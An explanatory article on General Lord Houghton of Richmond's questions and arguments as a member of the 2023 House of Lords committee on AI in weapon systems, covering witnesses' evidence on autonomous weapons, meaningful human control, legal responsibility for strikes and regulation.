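# Lord Houghton of Richmond on the House of Lords Committee on AI in Weapon Systems

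## What was the committee, and what did Lord Houghton bring to it?

General Lord Houghton of Richmond is a retired British Army officer who led the UK's armed forces as Chief of the Defence Staff from 2013 to 2016. He now sits in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, and in 2023 he was one of 13 members of a Lords select committee that examined the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons. The committee heard evidence from lawyers, engineers, officers, campaigners and a minister between March and September, and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. Lord Houghton was the only member who had headed the armed forces, and many of his questions to witnesses were about responsibility and control.

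### A committee with one subject and one year

Most Lords committees are permanent, but each year the House also sets up a few special inquiry committees, which study a single subject for about a year and dissolve once they have reported. They can call for written evidence, question witnesses in public, make visits and publish recommendations, but they cannot change the law or bind ministers. The Government has two months to respond to their reports, as the AI in Weapon Systems committee noted in UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), a short public summary of its findings. Ministers replied to that committee in February 2024, and the House debated its report that April.

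The idea for the inquiry came from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023), an article by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns on armed drones. Computer Weekly reported that the committee was created on 31 January 2023. UK Parliament's *AI in Weapon Systems Committee* page gave its remit as "to consider the use of artificial intelligence in weapon systems".

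The committee's title allowed a wider inquiry than the public argument at the time, which was mostly about autonomous weapons, the so-called killer robots. Noam Lubell, a professor of international law at the University of Essex, told members at their first public session that the title let them look at AI across the whole targeting cycle, the steps by which a force finds, identifies, selects and attacks a target. The exchange is in the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), the series of corrected transcripts that forms the main record of the inquiry.

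Lord Lisvane, a crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party group), chaired the committee. Drone Wars UK's *Lords Committee on AI in Weapons Systems* (2023) noted that he had been Clerk of the House of Commons, the most senior official there. At the outset he said the committee would examine the ethics of weapons that use AI, their practical use, the risk that they would speed up escalation, and their compliance with the law of war. While the inquiry was under way, he wrote in PoliticsHome that members would also visit research establishments in Cambridge, Glasgow and Edinburgh.

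According to Drone Wars UK, the committee held 13 public sessions, heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions. The witnesses below show the wide range it heard from.

| Session | Date in 2023 | Witnesses | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 March | Noam Lubell, Georgia Hinds, Daragh Murray | International law |
| 2 | 30 March | Yasmin Afina, Vincent Boulanin, Charles Ovink | Security policy, disarmament |
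| 3 | 20 April | Courtney Bowman, Kenneth Payne, James Black | Industry, strategy |
| 4 | 27 April | Mariarosaria Taddeo, Alexander Blanchard, Verity Coyle | Ethics, human rights |
| 5 | 11 May | Sir Lawrence Freedman | War studies |
| 6 | 25 May | Jurriaan van Diggelen, Dame Muffy Calder, Gopal Ramchurn | Computer science |
| 7 | 8 June | Lord Sedwill, Hugh Durrant-Whyte | National security, data science |
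| 8 | 8 June | Richard Moyes, Noel Sharkey, Paddy Walker | Campaigning, robotics, war studies |
| 9 | 15 June | Stuart Russell | Computer science |
| 10 | 15 June | James Johnson, Christopher King | Strategy, disarmament |
| 11 | 22 June | General Sir Chris Deverell, Tsvetelina van Benthem | Military command, law |
| 12 | 29 June | Laura Nolan, Taniel Yusef, Christian Enemark | Engineering, ethics |
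| 13 | 7 September | James Cartlidge MP, Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, Paul Lincoln | Ministry of Defence |

### The members

Twelve members sat with Lord Lisvane at the last session, on 7 September: Lords Houghton, Browne of Ladyton, Clement-Jones, Fairfax of Cameron, Grocott, Hamilton of Epsom, Mitchell, Sarfraz and Triesman, Baronesses Doocey and Hodgson of Abinger, and the Bishop of Coventry. Lord Mitchell and Lord Triesman had joined on 27 April. Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, a Labour peer associated with the Royal Navy, sat only in the early months.

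Other committee members besides Lord Houghton had experience in defence. Lord Browne had been Labour Secretary of State for Defence from 2006 to 2008, and Lord Hamilton had been Conservative minister for the armed forces from 1988 to 1993. Lord Browne's declared interests were almost all in arms control. He was vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear danger, and an ambassador for the HALO Trust, which clears landmines. Lord Hamilton, by contrast, asked at the first session whether new treaties would put British troops at a disadvantage against Russia, which he expected to ignore such treaties.

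Drone Wars UK complained that the panel came entirely from the political and military establishment. This is mostly accurate about the members' careers, especially Lord Houghton's. Their opinions are harder to infer from it, since a former Defence Secretary was among the members most worried that regulation would come too late.

### Lord Houghton's career and interests

Before he became Chief of the Defence Staff, Lord Houghton was deputy commander of the multinational force in Iraq, Chief of Joint Operations (the officer who runs British operations overseas from headquarters) and Vice Chief of the Defence Staff. He entered the Lords in 2017 and sits as a crossbencher.

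The Chief of the Defence Staff is the professional head of the armed forces and the chief military adviser to the Prime Minister and the Defence Secretary. Ministers, rather than the chief, decide whether to use force. In recent practice they have usually sought a vote in the Commons first, as they did before the air strikes on Islamic State in Iraq in 2014 and in Syria in 2015, both during Lord Houghton's term. The chief advises on what force can achieve, then turns the political decision into orders for the commanders who will carry it out. Those orders come with rules of engagement, which set when and how personnel may use force in a given operation. These rules can be much tighter than the law requires, so a pilot may lack permission to strike a lawful target.

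So he had worked for years in a system that passes authority to use lethal force down a chain of people, with limits at every level. His colleague Lord Hamilton described the military to the first witnesses as an ideal pyramid with "General Houghton at the top".

He also had commercial ties to the field. At that first session, where House rules required members to declare their interests, he said that he chaired or advised six defence and security businesses that use AI in their products: Draken, SecureCloud+, Thales UK, Tadaweb, Whitespace and Rebellion Defense. He named only three of them, Tadaweb, Whitespace and Thales, in two later Lords debates, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 24 July 2023 and the *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) on 19 April 2024. Thales is a large French defence and electronics group, and Tadaweb makes software for gathering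 intelligence from public sources.

Through these roles he presumably learned things about the state of the technology that a retired general would otherwise have had to learn from witnesses. They also tied him to companies that stand to gain if armed forces buy more AI. He was open about these ties each time, but they are relevant when reading his questions and speeches, particularly where he warns against giving up the benefits of the technology.

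The transcripts list Lord Houghton at 12 of the committee's 13 public sessions: 23 March, 30 March, 20 April, 27 April, 11 May, both sessions on 8 June (morning and late morning), both on 15 June (3 pm and 4.15 pm), 22 June, 29 June and 7 September. He missed the session on 25 May, when the Bishop of Coventry, standing in for Lord Lisvane, opened by asking what meaningful human control of a machine is, and three computer scientists spent much of the morning on the question. Lord Houghton was a member of the committee from 31 January to 23 November 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Lord Houghton of Richmond*, and joined the International Relations and Defence Committee in January 2024.

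### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a definition, but this one is close to the definition that Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gave the committee, and to the one that Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute gave a week later.

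Hinds's key point was that the user of such a weapon neither chooses nor knows the particular target or the exact time and place of the strike. The user launches it with a general profile of a target, and its sensors then trigger the strike. The weapon does not need AI to fit the ICRC definition, and a landmine is a very crude example.

Lubell doubted that the committee needed a definition at all. He said that some radar-homing missiles in service since the 1980s would meet many of the proposed definitions, while a system under full human supervision could raise all the same worries if AI was steering it. Daragh Murray of Queen Mary University of London gave the example of AI software that picks out a target from intelligence data, which an ordinary fighter jet then attacks. No autonomous weapon is involved, but an error by the software could still kill the wrong people. Lord Browne disagreed,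 replying that legislators had to start somewhere and that other bodies had managed to produce definitions.

The Royal Navy's Phalanx gun shows why the boundary is hard to draw. UK Defence Journal reported that it came up when the committee took evidence on ethics. Phalanx is a rapid-firing 20 mm gun, a warship's last defence against incoming missiles. Its radar searches for fast objects closing on the ship. A computer identifies threats, aims the gun, opens fire and corrects the aim by tracking both the target and the shells. In automatic mode it fires without human approval, because a missile may leave only seconds to respond. People still decide when to switch it on and in which mode, and they can stop it.

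Phalanx in that mode is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's test, and Hinds said that her organisation's definition included air defence systems on warships. Few people object to Phalanx, which fires at objects rather than people, usually at sea, for short periods and close to the ship. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI strategy sets out a five-step scale of autonomy, from "human operated" to "highly autonomous". Phalanx best fits the fourth step, "conditional autonomy", where an operator selects an action and the system carries it out under supervision in specified conditions.

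### The law and the human role

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires an attacker to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires. Lubell told the committee that software can already estimate the civilian harm from a strike, but that nobody could yet imagine a machine weighing that harm against the military advantage.

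The law also applies before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires a state to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, a process known as an Article 36 review. (The campaign group Article 36, whose managing director gave evidence in June, is named after the same clause.) Boulanin thought these reviews were one reason armies adopt AI more slowly than commercial firms do. Lubell was concerned that a review examines a weapon at one moment, but software keeps changing, sometimes on its own, and it is unclear when lawyers should review it again.

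Meaningful human control is the idea that a human must keep real influence over a weapon's use of force, though people disagree about how much. Engineers often distinguish a human "in the loop", who can start or stop each action, from a human "on the loop", who oversees the whole system without dealing with each event. Dame Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow explained these terms at the May session. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch AI researcher, added what he called prior control, in which people think through what might happen, fix the machine's instructions in advance, and then let it act on them.

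The Ministry of Defence preferred another phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement". This means that the human role varies with the situation and may come at any stage of a weapon's life, including its design. Lubell thought the phrase was correct but asked what it meant in practice. He said that he could list 20 contexts and that the appropriate involvement might differ in each.

### British policy in 2023

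The ministry had set out its approach in a 2022 paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The paper contained five ethical principles for AI in defence and announced an ethics advisory panel, as Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* recounted. The ministry's policy was that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The policy also required context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that used AI to identify, select and attack targets.

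Yet the UK had no official definition of an AWS. In written evidence that UK Parliament quoted, the ministry gave two reasons: such terms had taken on meanings beyond the literal one, and a narrow definition could soon become outdated and hinder international talks. Both are reasonable, but outsiders cannot easily check a promise not to own fully autonomous weapons if the ministry will not say what they are. Lubell recalled that Britain and the United States had at times described the same systems in opposite terms, with one government saying it used them under human supervision and the other that it had none and never would.

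## Who is responsible when a commander releases an autonomous weapon?

Lord Houghton argued that a commander who releases an autonomous weapon delegates nothing to it, but authorises its autonomy and keeps the legal responsibility. He gave this answer, his fullest on the subject, on 20 April 2023, when the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee heard four witnesses from industry and strategic studies. He spoke only once in the session, at Question 32, when he put his own reasoning to the witnesses for comment.

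### The argument in Question 32

He was opening a group of questions about what context-appropriate human involvement and meaningful human control would mean in real operations. He began by doubting their premise that human involvement is good and the machine is bad. The witnesses had already hinted that this might not always be true. Keith Dear, a former military intelligence officer then at the technology company Fujitsu, had told members earlier that morning that if machines made fewer errors than people in the same tests, it would be unethical not to give the machines the job. Dear also imagined a bereaved parent suing the Ministry of Defence for leaving a decision to a human.

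Lord Houghton then described how British forces are authorised to use lethal force. The authority starts with the royal prerogative, the old powers of the Crown that ministers now exercise, and passes through ministers to commanders on the battlefield. It moves down the chain through rules of engagement and through targeting directives, which set what a force may attack and on whose approval. Everyone who receives this authority should understand that they must comply with IHL.

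On this account, each delegation passes on both legal authority to use force and a responsibility to use judgment in applying it. A captain with permission to fire on a building still has to decide what to do when a family walks in. Houghton said a machine can take on neither the authority nor the judgment, at least "in the way that we normally understand it". He did not argue for this claim, but it is the orthodox view. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, have affirmed that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines.

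Lord Houghton called releasing the weapon "authorising autonomy", which is different from giving it authority. A human who understands the weapon's capabilities, the risks and the setting permits it to act alone and stays legally responsible. Similarly, an owner who lets a dog off the lead gives it no authority. The owner chooses the time and place and is responsible if the dog bites someone.

If this is right, the moment of release matters most, and he asked the witnesses which risks a human should weigh at that moment. He listed some that had already come up, such as whether the person or the machine was better at the task and whether the machine could fail safely. He thought a machine might sometimes be better on proportionality and discrimination, in which case the effort should go into training people to release it well. He also suggested that the authority to release some weapons should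 be held at quite a high level, particularly for "thousands of swarming independent bits of machines". He asked the witnesses what he had missed.

### The four answers

Courtney Bowman, who directed privacy and civil liberties engineering at the American data company Palantir, answered that machines can measure a battlefield and recommend actions but cannot make the value judgments that distinction and proportionality require. People do not understand how they make such judgments, he said, let alone how to program them. He also warned that an operator who has not been trained to understand a system's limits, or the confidence level of a given assessment, will not know when to step in, so he wanted a weapon's risk profile to include the training its operator needs.

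Kenneth Payne, professor of strategy at King's College London, explained why the usual military model fits machines badly. British forces practise mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and lets them decide how. This works because the commander can expect subordinates to think along broadly similar lines, and the forces work hard to teach them a shared culture that a machine has not been taught.

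Payne was also doubtful about meaningful human control, which he called "the last trench-line that is being defended" in a long retreat from keeping a human in the loop. He thought the extreme cases were easy. A leader deciding whether to launch nuclear missiles has perhaps 20 minutes, and the stakes are vast, so a human can and should decide. A warship's Phalanx gun must fire too quickly for a human to decide. Most military uses fall between the two, and with swarms nobody will be able to control every decision each machine makes. Anyone who uses them accepts some risk that operators will defer to the machine uncritically, and some risk to justice when it goes wrong. He said a company or a government might still be punished, but he did not see how restorative justice would work after a machine had committed a war crime.

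Addressing the doubt about human involvement, James Black of the research institute RAND Europe argued that a fair comparison has to count human failings too, because soldiers get tired, angry and traumatised, and a very small number commit war crimes. It also has to include what may happen if the weapon isn't used, such as a hypersonic missile hitting a ship. But he thought that "the biggest risk is our lack of understanding of risk". Officers are promoted because they can fly an aircraft or storm a hill and then lead others, not because they know about AI, so he wanted the forces to teach it at every rank.

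Dear disagreed with the other witnesses about trust. He said that commanders mostly do not trust the people they delegate to. Instead, they train them, set limits, and check that they stay within those limits, and they can do broadly the same with machines. He did see some new checks to make before release, such as whether the training data has been tested for bias, and whether the system will degrade gracefully or raise a warning if an enemy tries to manipulate it. His example was an enemy who puts anti-aircraft weapons on hospital roofs, which both human operators and the machine would need new training to deal with.

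Dear's answer is the most practical of the four, and it weakens part of Lord Houghton's argument. If delegating to a soldier already consists of training, limits and checks, then releasing a machine looks much like any other delegation. Dear had said earlier in the session that when a subordinate goes rogue, the forces examine how they selected and trained that person, and that they could examine a machine's data and orders in the same way. The difference is that a court can afterwards try the rogue soldier but not the machine.

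### Releasing a swarm

Suppose a commander wants to release 1,000 small drones to destroy mobile air-defence radars across a wide strip of enemy territory. The drones find their own targets and share their sensor data. The enemy is jamming communications, so the commander may not be able to call them back.

On Lord Houghton's account, ministers have approved the operation, the targeting directive allows attacks on radars, and the rules of engagement set further limits. The officer who releases the drones holds these permissions, and so has to know what the drones will identify as a radar, how often they were wrong in tests, who lives in the strip, and what a drone does when it finds nothing. The officer can also reduce the risk. Vincent Boulanin had told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 30 March that a user could restrict the types of target, limit a weapon's loitering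 time to ten minutes instead of three hours, warn civilians away, or keep someone able to intervene. In this case, jamming would prevent anyone from intervening.

An officer who authorises a swarm should expect something to go wrong, without knowing where. A week after Question 32, Lord Houghton spoke of weapons that repeated testing had shown to be fail-safe 99.9% of the time. That sounds excellent for a single missile, but if 1,000 drones each make one attack, it means one failure per release on average, and about a 63% chance of at least one if the failures are independent. They may well not be, since all the drones would run the same software and could all misread the same object. Payne talked about swarms of 10,000, where the average would be ten failures.

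This seems a good reason to keep the authority at a senior level, though Lord Houghton mentioned only the number of machines and did not elaborate. A senior headquarters has more lawyers and intelligence staff, and can weigh the likely errors against the needs of the whole campaign. It is also slower and further from the ground, problems that mission command exists largely to avoid. Black's point about promotion is another difficulty, because a more senior officer does not necessarily understand the software. None of the four witnesses took up the suggestion.

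### Who answers for a strike nobody foresaw?

Suppose one of the drones destroys an ambulance. The weapon had passed its legal review, the officer followed the instructions, and nobody had seen it make this mistake before. On Lord Houghton's account, the officer remains responsible. Philosophers have long disputed whether that is enough.

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026). Manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but a machine that learns can behave in ways its maker could not predict. Matthias concluded that society must either ban such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. According to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), he argued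 that morality in war requires someone who can justly answer for a killing. If no human can, and the machine is not a moral agent, then using the weapon is wrong.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) gives a reply very close to Lord Houghton's. It discusses Sparrow's own case, in which a commander activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person. The paper argues that the commander had control and remains open to moral blame, because the commander chose whether to activate the weapon.

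That argument works well against a reckless commander but is less convincing against a careful one, because blame usually depends on what a person could foresee as well as on what they controlled. Few people would blame a driver for a crash if the brakes failed a day after the car passed its inspection, even though the driver controlled the ignition. The swarm falls somewhere in between, because its commander could not foresee the error involving this ambulance but could foresee roughly one error, and can fairly be held responsible for accepting that rate. If a weapon does something that no test had suggested, the commander cannot be held responsible even on that basis.

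The law leaves a similar gap in responsibility. Georgia Hinds of the ICRC told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee at its first session that most legal systems require intent for individual criminal guilt, so a system that produces a result no human intended causes "a fundamental break". She also explained that, under international humanitarian law, a commander is judged on the information available at the time. An attack that turns out to cause excessive harm may still have been lawful if a reasonable commander would have made the same decision.

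Command responsibility may not help much. It makes superiors liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that it makes the problem worse. Time passes between authorisation and attack, which lets a commander deny knowing what the system would do, and a system working at machine speed may cause harm without warning. The state, however, remains responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, including strikes carried out by autonomous weapons.

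Noam Lubell thought people had made accountability sound harder than it is. In reply to a question from Lord Hamilton, he said investigators should proceed as they would with any other weapon. A commander who broke the operating instructions or meant to harm civilians is responsible. Otherwise, investigators look for a mechanical fault, then for a software flaw. If they still cannot explain the strike, the force must withdraw the weapon, and anyone who keeps using it is responsible for doing so.

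This is sensible and fits Lord Houghton's account, but it deals best with the second unexplained strike. For the first, his account identifies who must explain the decision to release the weapon, but that doesn't make the person guilty of a crime, and often they will not be. Payne's worry about restorative justice also remains. The state can pay compensation to the families, but restorative justice normally needs a wrongdoer who can face the people harmed and admit what happened.

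### His questions in the other early sessions

Lord Houghton had been developing this argument since the first session, on 23 March, when he asked whether a human could delegate a decision to a machine and still be liable if it turned out badly. He said that the battlefield was already full of flawed decisions, and that where time was short and bystanders were not at risk, the machine was "a far better option". Lubell and Daragh Murray both disliked the word "delegate". Lubell said that such a weapon is a tool that carries out a function and does not make decisions. Hinds disputed the benefits and said that algorithms cope badly when circumstances change. Lord Houghton later suggested that the Ministry of Defence's policy already met the witnesses' concerns. Only Lubell replied, and he found the policy reasonable but short of practical detail.

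Lord Houghton may have accepted the point about delegation, since he was making it himself by 20 April. His wording still varied, and on 27 April he again spoke of a person who had "delegated authority to an autonomous system", but a human stays responsible in every version.

On 30 March Lord Houghton proposed three routes to legal compliance that needed no new law: selective bans, technical limits on autonomy, and better battlefield rules. Boulanin replied with the control measures described above. Charles Ovink of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs was more sceptical. Lord Houghton asked him why a fully autonomous system should be prohibited if testing had shown that it was understandable and its risks acceptable. Ovink called that "a very big 'if'", and said that a human would still have to be accountable. Lord Houghton answered that the minister who had approved its use would be. Ovink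 agreed that the minister would be legally responsible, but asked how far anyone could hold them accountable for system behaviour they could not reasonably have expected. Lord Houghton said that humans are probably as likely to get things wrong as machines. This may be true, but it does not answer Ovink's question about accountability.

Yasmin Afina of the think tank Chatham House was closer to Lord Houghton's view. She said that there will always be an accountable human, and that the harder task is choosing where the benefits of AI outweigh its risks. She described targeting software that freezes until an operator confirms that the target is lawful.

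At the session on 27 April, Lord Houghton asked why witnesses concerned about ethics had not objected to electronic warfare, which has long involved jamming and deceiving an enemy's equipment. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford philosopher, replied that she had written about it for years. She said AI was different because its effects are harder to control, and sabotage could end in a disaster with no culprit.

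Later in that session, Houghton divided military AI into systems that inform a decision, make it or carry it out, and asked whether existing rules could cover all three. Taddeo warned that an officer might have to take responsibility for something they neither controlled nor understood. Houghton suggested that external boards could approve weapons after repeated testing and so relieve commanders of judgments that would otherwise overload them. He knew such reviews existed but could not remember their name, calling them "something 38 or 36".

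Taddeo agreed in principle but said nobody yet had the criteria for such approvals. Alexander Blanchard of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, told the House of Lords committee that an Article 36 review establishes only that a weapon is not inherently unlawful. Whether a particular use is lawful still depends on the circumstances. A board can therefore reduce a commander's burden, but it cannot decide for the commander whether to release the weapon.

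Sir Lawrence Freedman, the historian of war, appeared alone on 11 May. Lord Houghton told him that a commander cannot delegate legal or moral responsibility to a machine, but can exercise judgment in "permitting automaticity", and that this would take a lot of high-quality training. He joked that these sessions were like staff college, where half of any question is meant to influence one's classmates, and asked Freedman either to challenge his view or to help him win his colleagues over.

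Freedman told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which works out within seconds which incoming missiles to intercept, leave no room for human intervention. He said choosing what to attack was very different, and he wanted humans firmly in the loop for those decisions. Lord Houghton replied that the danger lay in commanders who did not understand the "envelope of lethality", meaning the full range of harm a weapon might do. He asked whether forces could still respect distinction and proportionality if testing had established that range and the commander knew it. Freedman said yes, but added that in war things go wrong and trusted systems break down. He said that, as a general rule, the more narrowly people define a machine's task, the more likely they are to stay in control of it, which is why he thought air defence suited AI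 so well.

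## How much human control and regulation did he think these weapons need?

Lord Houghton thought autonomous weapons would need some form of human control for the foreseeable future. He thought the amount should depend on the task, and that a ship defending itself against missiles could operate with almost none. He also thought governments could deal with AI on the battlefield by extending existing rules, and by September 2023 he was asking the Ministry of Defence where it could loosen them.

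### Question 140

Lord Houghton set out his view of human control on 22 June 2023, at Question 140. The witnesses were General Sir Chris Deverell, a former head of Joint Forces Command, and Tsvetelina van Benthem, an international law researcher at Oxford. According to the AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he warned them that members had reached the dangerous stage of thinking they knew more than they did.

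He then divided AI into narrow, general and super-intelligent, categories he took from the committee's papers. He thought the results of a super-intelligent system would be beyond human comprehension, so a weapon using one would not be permissible on a battlefield. Weapons with narrow or general AI could be permissible, as long as people kept relevant control somewhere in the system. His example of narrow AI was a ship defending itself in an obvious battle, where it is fairly easy to comply with IHL and the weapon could have almost full autonomy. He was less sure how much control people should keep over general AI. He asked whether the witnesses agreed, and what this would require of the forces in training, command and competence.

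Deverell did not recognise the third category. He said that people in the field usually distinguish artificial general intelligence, which could do any task better than a human, from narrow AI, which does specific tasks. General AI did not yet exist, he said, though he had recently heard an Oxford academic say it was five to seven years away. Existing software could predict whether an object on the battlefield should be labelled "tank" or "bush". Lord Houghton apologised and said that definitions in this subject were elusive.

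The correction matters because his categories did not separate how many tasks a system can do from whether people can understand its results. Image-recognition software may only label vehicles, yet its engineers may be unable to explain why it labelled a particular bus a tank. A ban on incomprehensible weapons would therefore also cover some narrow AI, unless a weapon counts as comprehensible when the commander knows from tests what it will do.

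For the time being, Deverell agreed with him that people had to control the decision to use lethal force, because machines still made mistakes. But he could imagine a weapon that always found the right target and always hit it in a way that complied with IHL, and he saw no reason in principle why a machine should never make the decision.

He also thought the training would be manageable. Forces already teach people what their weapons can do, and they could explain an autonomous weapon's abilities and limits to a commander in the same way, leaving a low but not zero chance of error. When Lord Triesman asked how this would work in a fast-changing battle, Deverell gave a longer list that included modelling and simulation during design, extensive trials, monitoring in use and regular reviews. Someone would also have to decide against using the weapon if conditions had changed too much.

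Van Benthem started from the law, which does not use the terms "autonomy" or "human control". IHL imposes specific duties on those who choose targets and the means of attacking them, and she wanted to ask what each duty required. IHL might not contain a general rule of human control. States found it easy to agree that control was essential because they meant different things by it. She later told Lord Fairfax that for some people it could mean programming the weapon and training its users, while others thought a person had to approve every use of force, which is more than IHL demands. Deverell accepted that IHL does not expressly require human control, so a weapon without it could in principle be lawful.

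### A ship and a town

These differences hardly matter for a ship firing Phalanx at incoming missiles, usually far from civilians. The crew need to know that the gun is reliable, by Deverell's reasoning, or to be able to meet their legal duties when they decide to switch it on, by van Benthem's. Either way, they can let it fire by itself, as Lord Houghton said.

If a weapon searching a town for rocket launchers found one beside a block of flats, Lord Houghton would keep a human involved, but he did not say how. By Deverell's reasoning, a person should check the strike because the machine may have mistaken a lorry for a launcher or misjudged the blast, and the check becomes less necessary as the machine improves.

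Van Benthem's approach means checking each duty separately, including whether the vehicle is a military object and whether the harm to people in the flats would be excessive compared with the advantage of destroying it. An officer who approved the launch an hour earlier may have had good grounds for judging the first but none for judging the second, because nobody knew where the launcher would be. Approval at launch could therefore count as human control and still leave a legal duty unmet.

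### The case for tighter limits

On 29 June Lord Houghton, who was getting impatient, told three more sceptical witnesses that the AI in Weapons Systems Committee wanted to make progress while its witnesses wanted to add complexity. He asked them to agree that Britain's policy should be to "proceed with caution", the phrase that later became the title of the committee's report.

He proposed two limits. The forces should never bring into service a weapon whose autonomous output people could not understand or predict, because nobody could train a commander to release it. Every weapon they used should also stay under meaningful human control, so that it could never go from information to decision to attack without a human being able to intervene. Within those limits, the forces could gradually find out whether machines could handle distinction and proportionality. The commander who authorised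 the autonomy would remain legally responsible.

Christian Enemark, professor of international relations at the University of Southampton, replied that caution can be a military advantage. A force that adopts a weapon too hastily may kill its own troops or see a conflict escalate faster than it can control. Lord Houghton complained that Enemark had taken him to be advocating an arms race.

Lord Houghton and Enemark disagreed more deeply about distinction and proportionality. Enemark said that only humans can make these judgments, and that a machine making them was arguably "philosophical nonsense". Lord Houghton replied that other people thought a silicon chip could do anything a human could, and that he would wait until someone had absolutely proved it. Enemark said nobody could prove it, because it was impossible. Lord Houghton answered that, in that case, the forces would never reach the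 problem that worried Enemark and could still proceed cautiously.

This reply works only if both men would accept the same proof. Tests might show that a machine's strikes match those that good officers would have ordered. That might well satisfy a defence ministry, but it would not satisfy Enemark, who had told the Bishop of Coventry a few minutes earlier that IHL and military ethics are arguably a system for ensuring that humans control the use of force and take responsibility for it. A ministry that relied on test results could exceed his limit while believing it was still being cautious.

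Laura Nolan raised more practical objections. She is a software engineer who left Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and she had worked with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Lord Houghton was counting on humans to step in when a weapon went wrong. Nolan said that people are extremely bad at supervising machines that are usually right, because the job is so boring. They also tend to trust the machine. The week before, she had put a bug into her own code by accepting a change that ChatGPT suggested in a bad review.

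She also doubted that commanders could predict the effects of the weapons they released. They must judge the likely harm without knowing exactly what a weapon will hit or when, and the number of possible outcomes grows as more machines and people interact. Even simple automation can surprise its users. She retold a story from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, about a navy pilot who tried to fire a dummy missile in an exercise. The aircraft detected a blockage in the dummy missile's tube, switched to another tube and fired a live missile.

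Lord Houghton thought that a weapon should not enter service if nobody could forecast its behaviour, but this standard is very hard to meet. Hugh Durrant-Whyte, a data scientist who had worked at the Ministry of Defence, had told the AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 8 June that no amount of testing can guarantee that software will work in every circumstance. He hoped that mathematical proofs would eventually provide that guarantee, but he did not expect them soon. Lord Houghton presumably meant something less than certainty, such as a known and acceptable range of error. If so, a lot depends on how closely the tests resemble the place where the forces will use the weapon.

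Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who also worked with the campaign, described how software can misidentify a target. It turns an image into numbers, finds which side of a mathematical boundary they fall on, and applies the label for that side. Even when it calculates correctly, it can label a cat as a dog. She feared that people on the ground would report dead civilians while the weapon's record showed a military base.

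When Yusef cited the states' agreement that accountability cannot pass to machines, Lord Houghton offered automatic ship defences as a counterexample. She answered that Phalanx responds to the ballistic signature of an incoming object and does not have to weigh civilian harm. Nolan added that the crew of a defensive system are beside it and can look out of the window, which is very different from using a weapon that roams around choosing its own targets.

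In a note on the transcript, Yusef also said that Phalanx had shot down airliners by mistake, and gave the example of an Iranian passenger jet during the Iran-Iraq War. She was wrong about the weapon, as the American cruiser Vincennes shot down that jet in 1988 with missiles its captain had authorised. The case is better evidence of how badly people can misread data from their systems.

Lord Houghton said he was not an idiot and knew the difference between a ship and a built-up area. He argued that better technology might gradually let forces delegate safely in more situations. Nolan said the campaigners were not asking anyone to give up missile defences. They wanted a binding treaty, and Yusef said it should ban weapons from selecting and attacking people, who are harder for software to recognise than big pieces of metal. Lord Houghton's proposal, by contrast, would have allowed a weapon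 that targets people, provided that it was predictable and under human control.

### Extending the existing rules

Lord Houghton had explained his view of regulation on 8 June, when Durrant-Whyte appeared with Lord Sedwill, a former National Security Adviser. He said countries could deal with AI weapons in open war by extending their existing battlefield rules, with meaningful human control as one element. He saw far greater risks in the grey zone, where hostile states could use AI to spread false stories, fix elections, or cut off food and power without starting a war.

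Both witnesses broadly agreed. Sedwill would not have listed AI as a single national risk, because it often makes existing risks worse, but he thought deepfakes in elections might now deserve their own entry. He recalled that after the Salisbury poisonings of 2018, Russia put out about two dozen competing stories to drown out the British account, and he thought AI could do this on an industrial scale. Durrant-Whyte said Britain's adversaries were better at such work, partly because no rules held them back.

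But Sedwill had also said that, while individual autonomous weapons have a long history, letting an algorithm run the whole of Britain's missile defence, from identifying a threat to launching an interceptor, would be "a qualitatively different thing". This suggests a limit to existing rules, because rules about when a commander may release a weapon do not obviously cover a system that does much of the commander's job.

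Deverell was closer to Lord Houghton, thinking that existing law could be enough, that clarifying it would help, and that a new treaty was neither likely nor necessary. Van Benthem also favoured clarification, but warned that calling for it would become "a tool for discursive procrastination" unless Britain went into detail.

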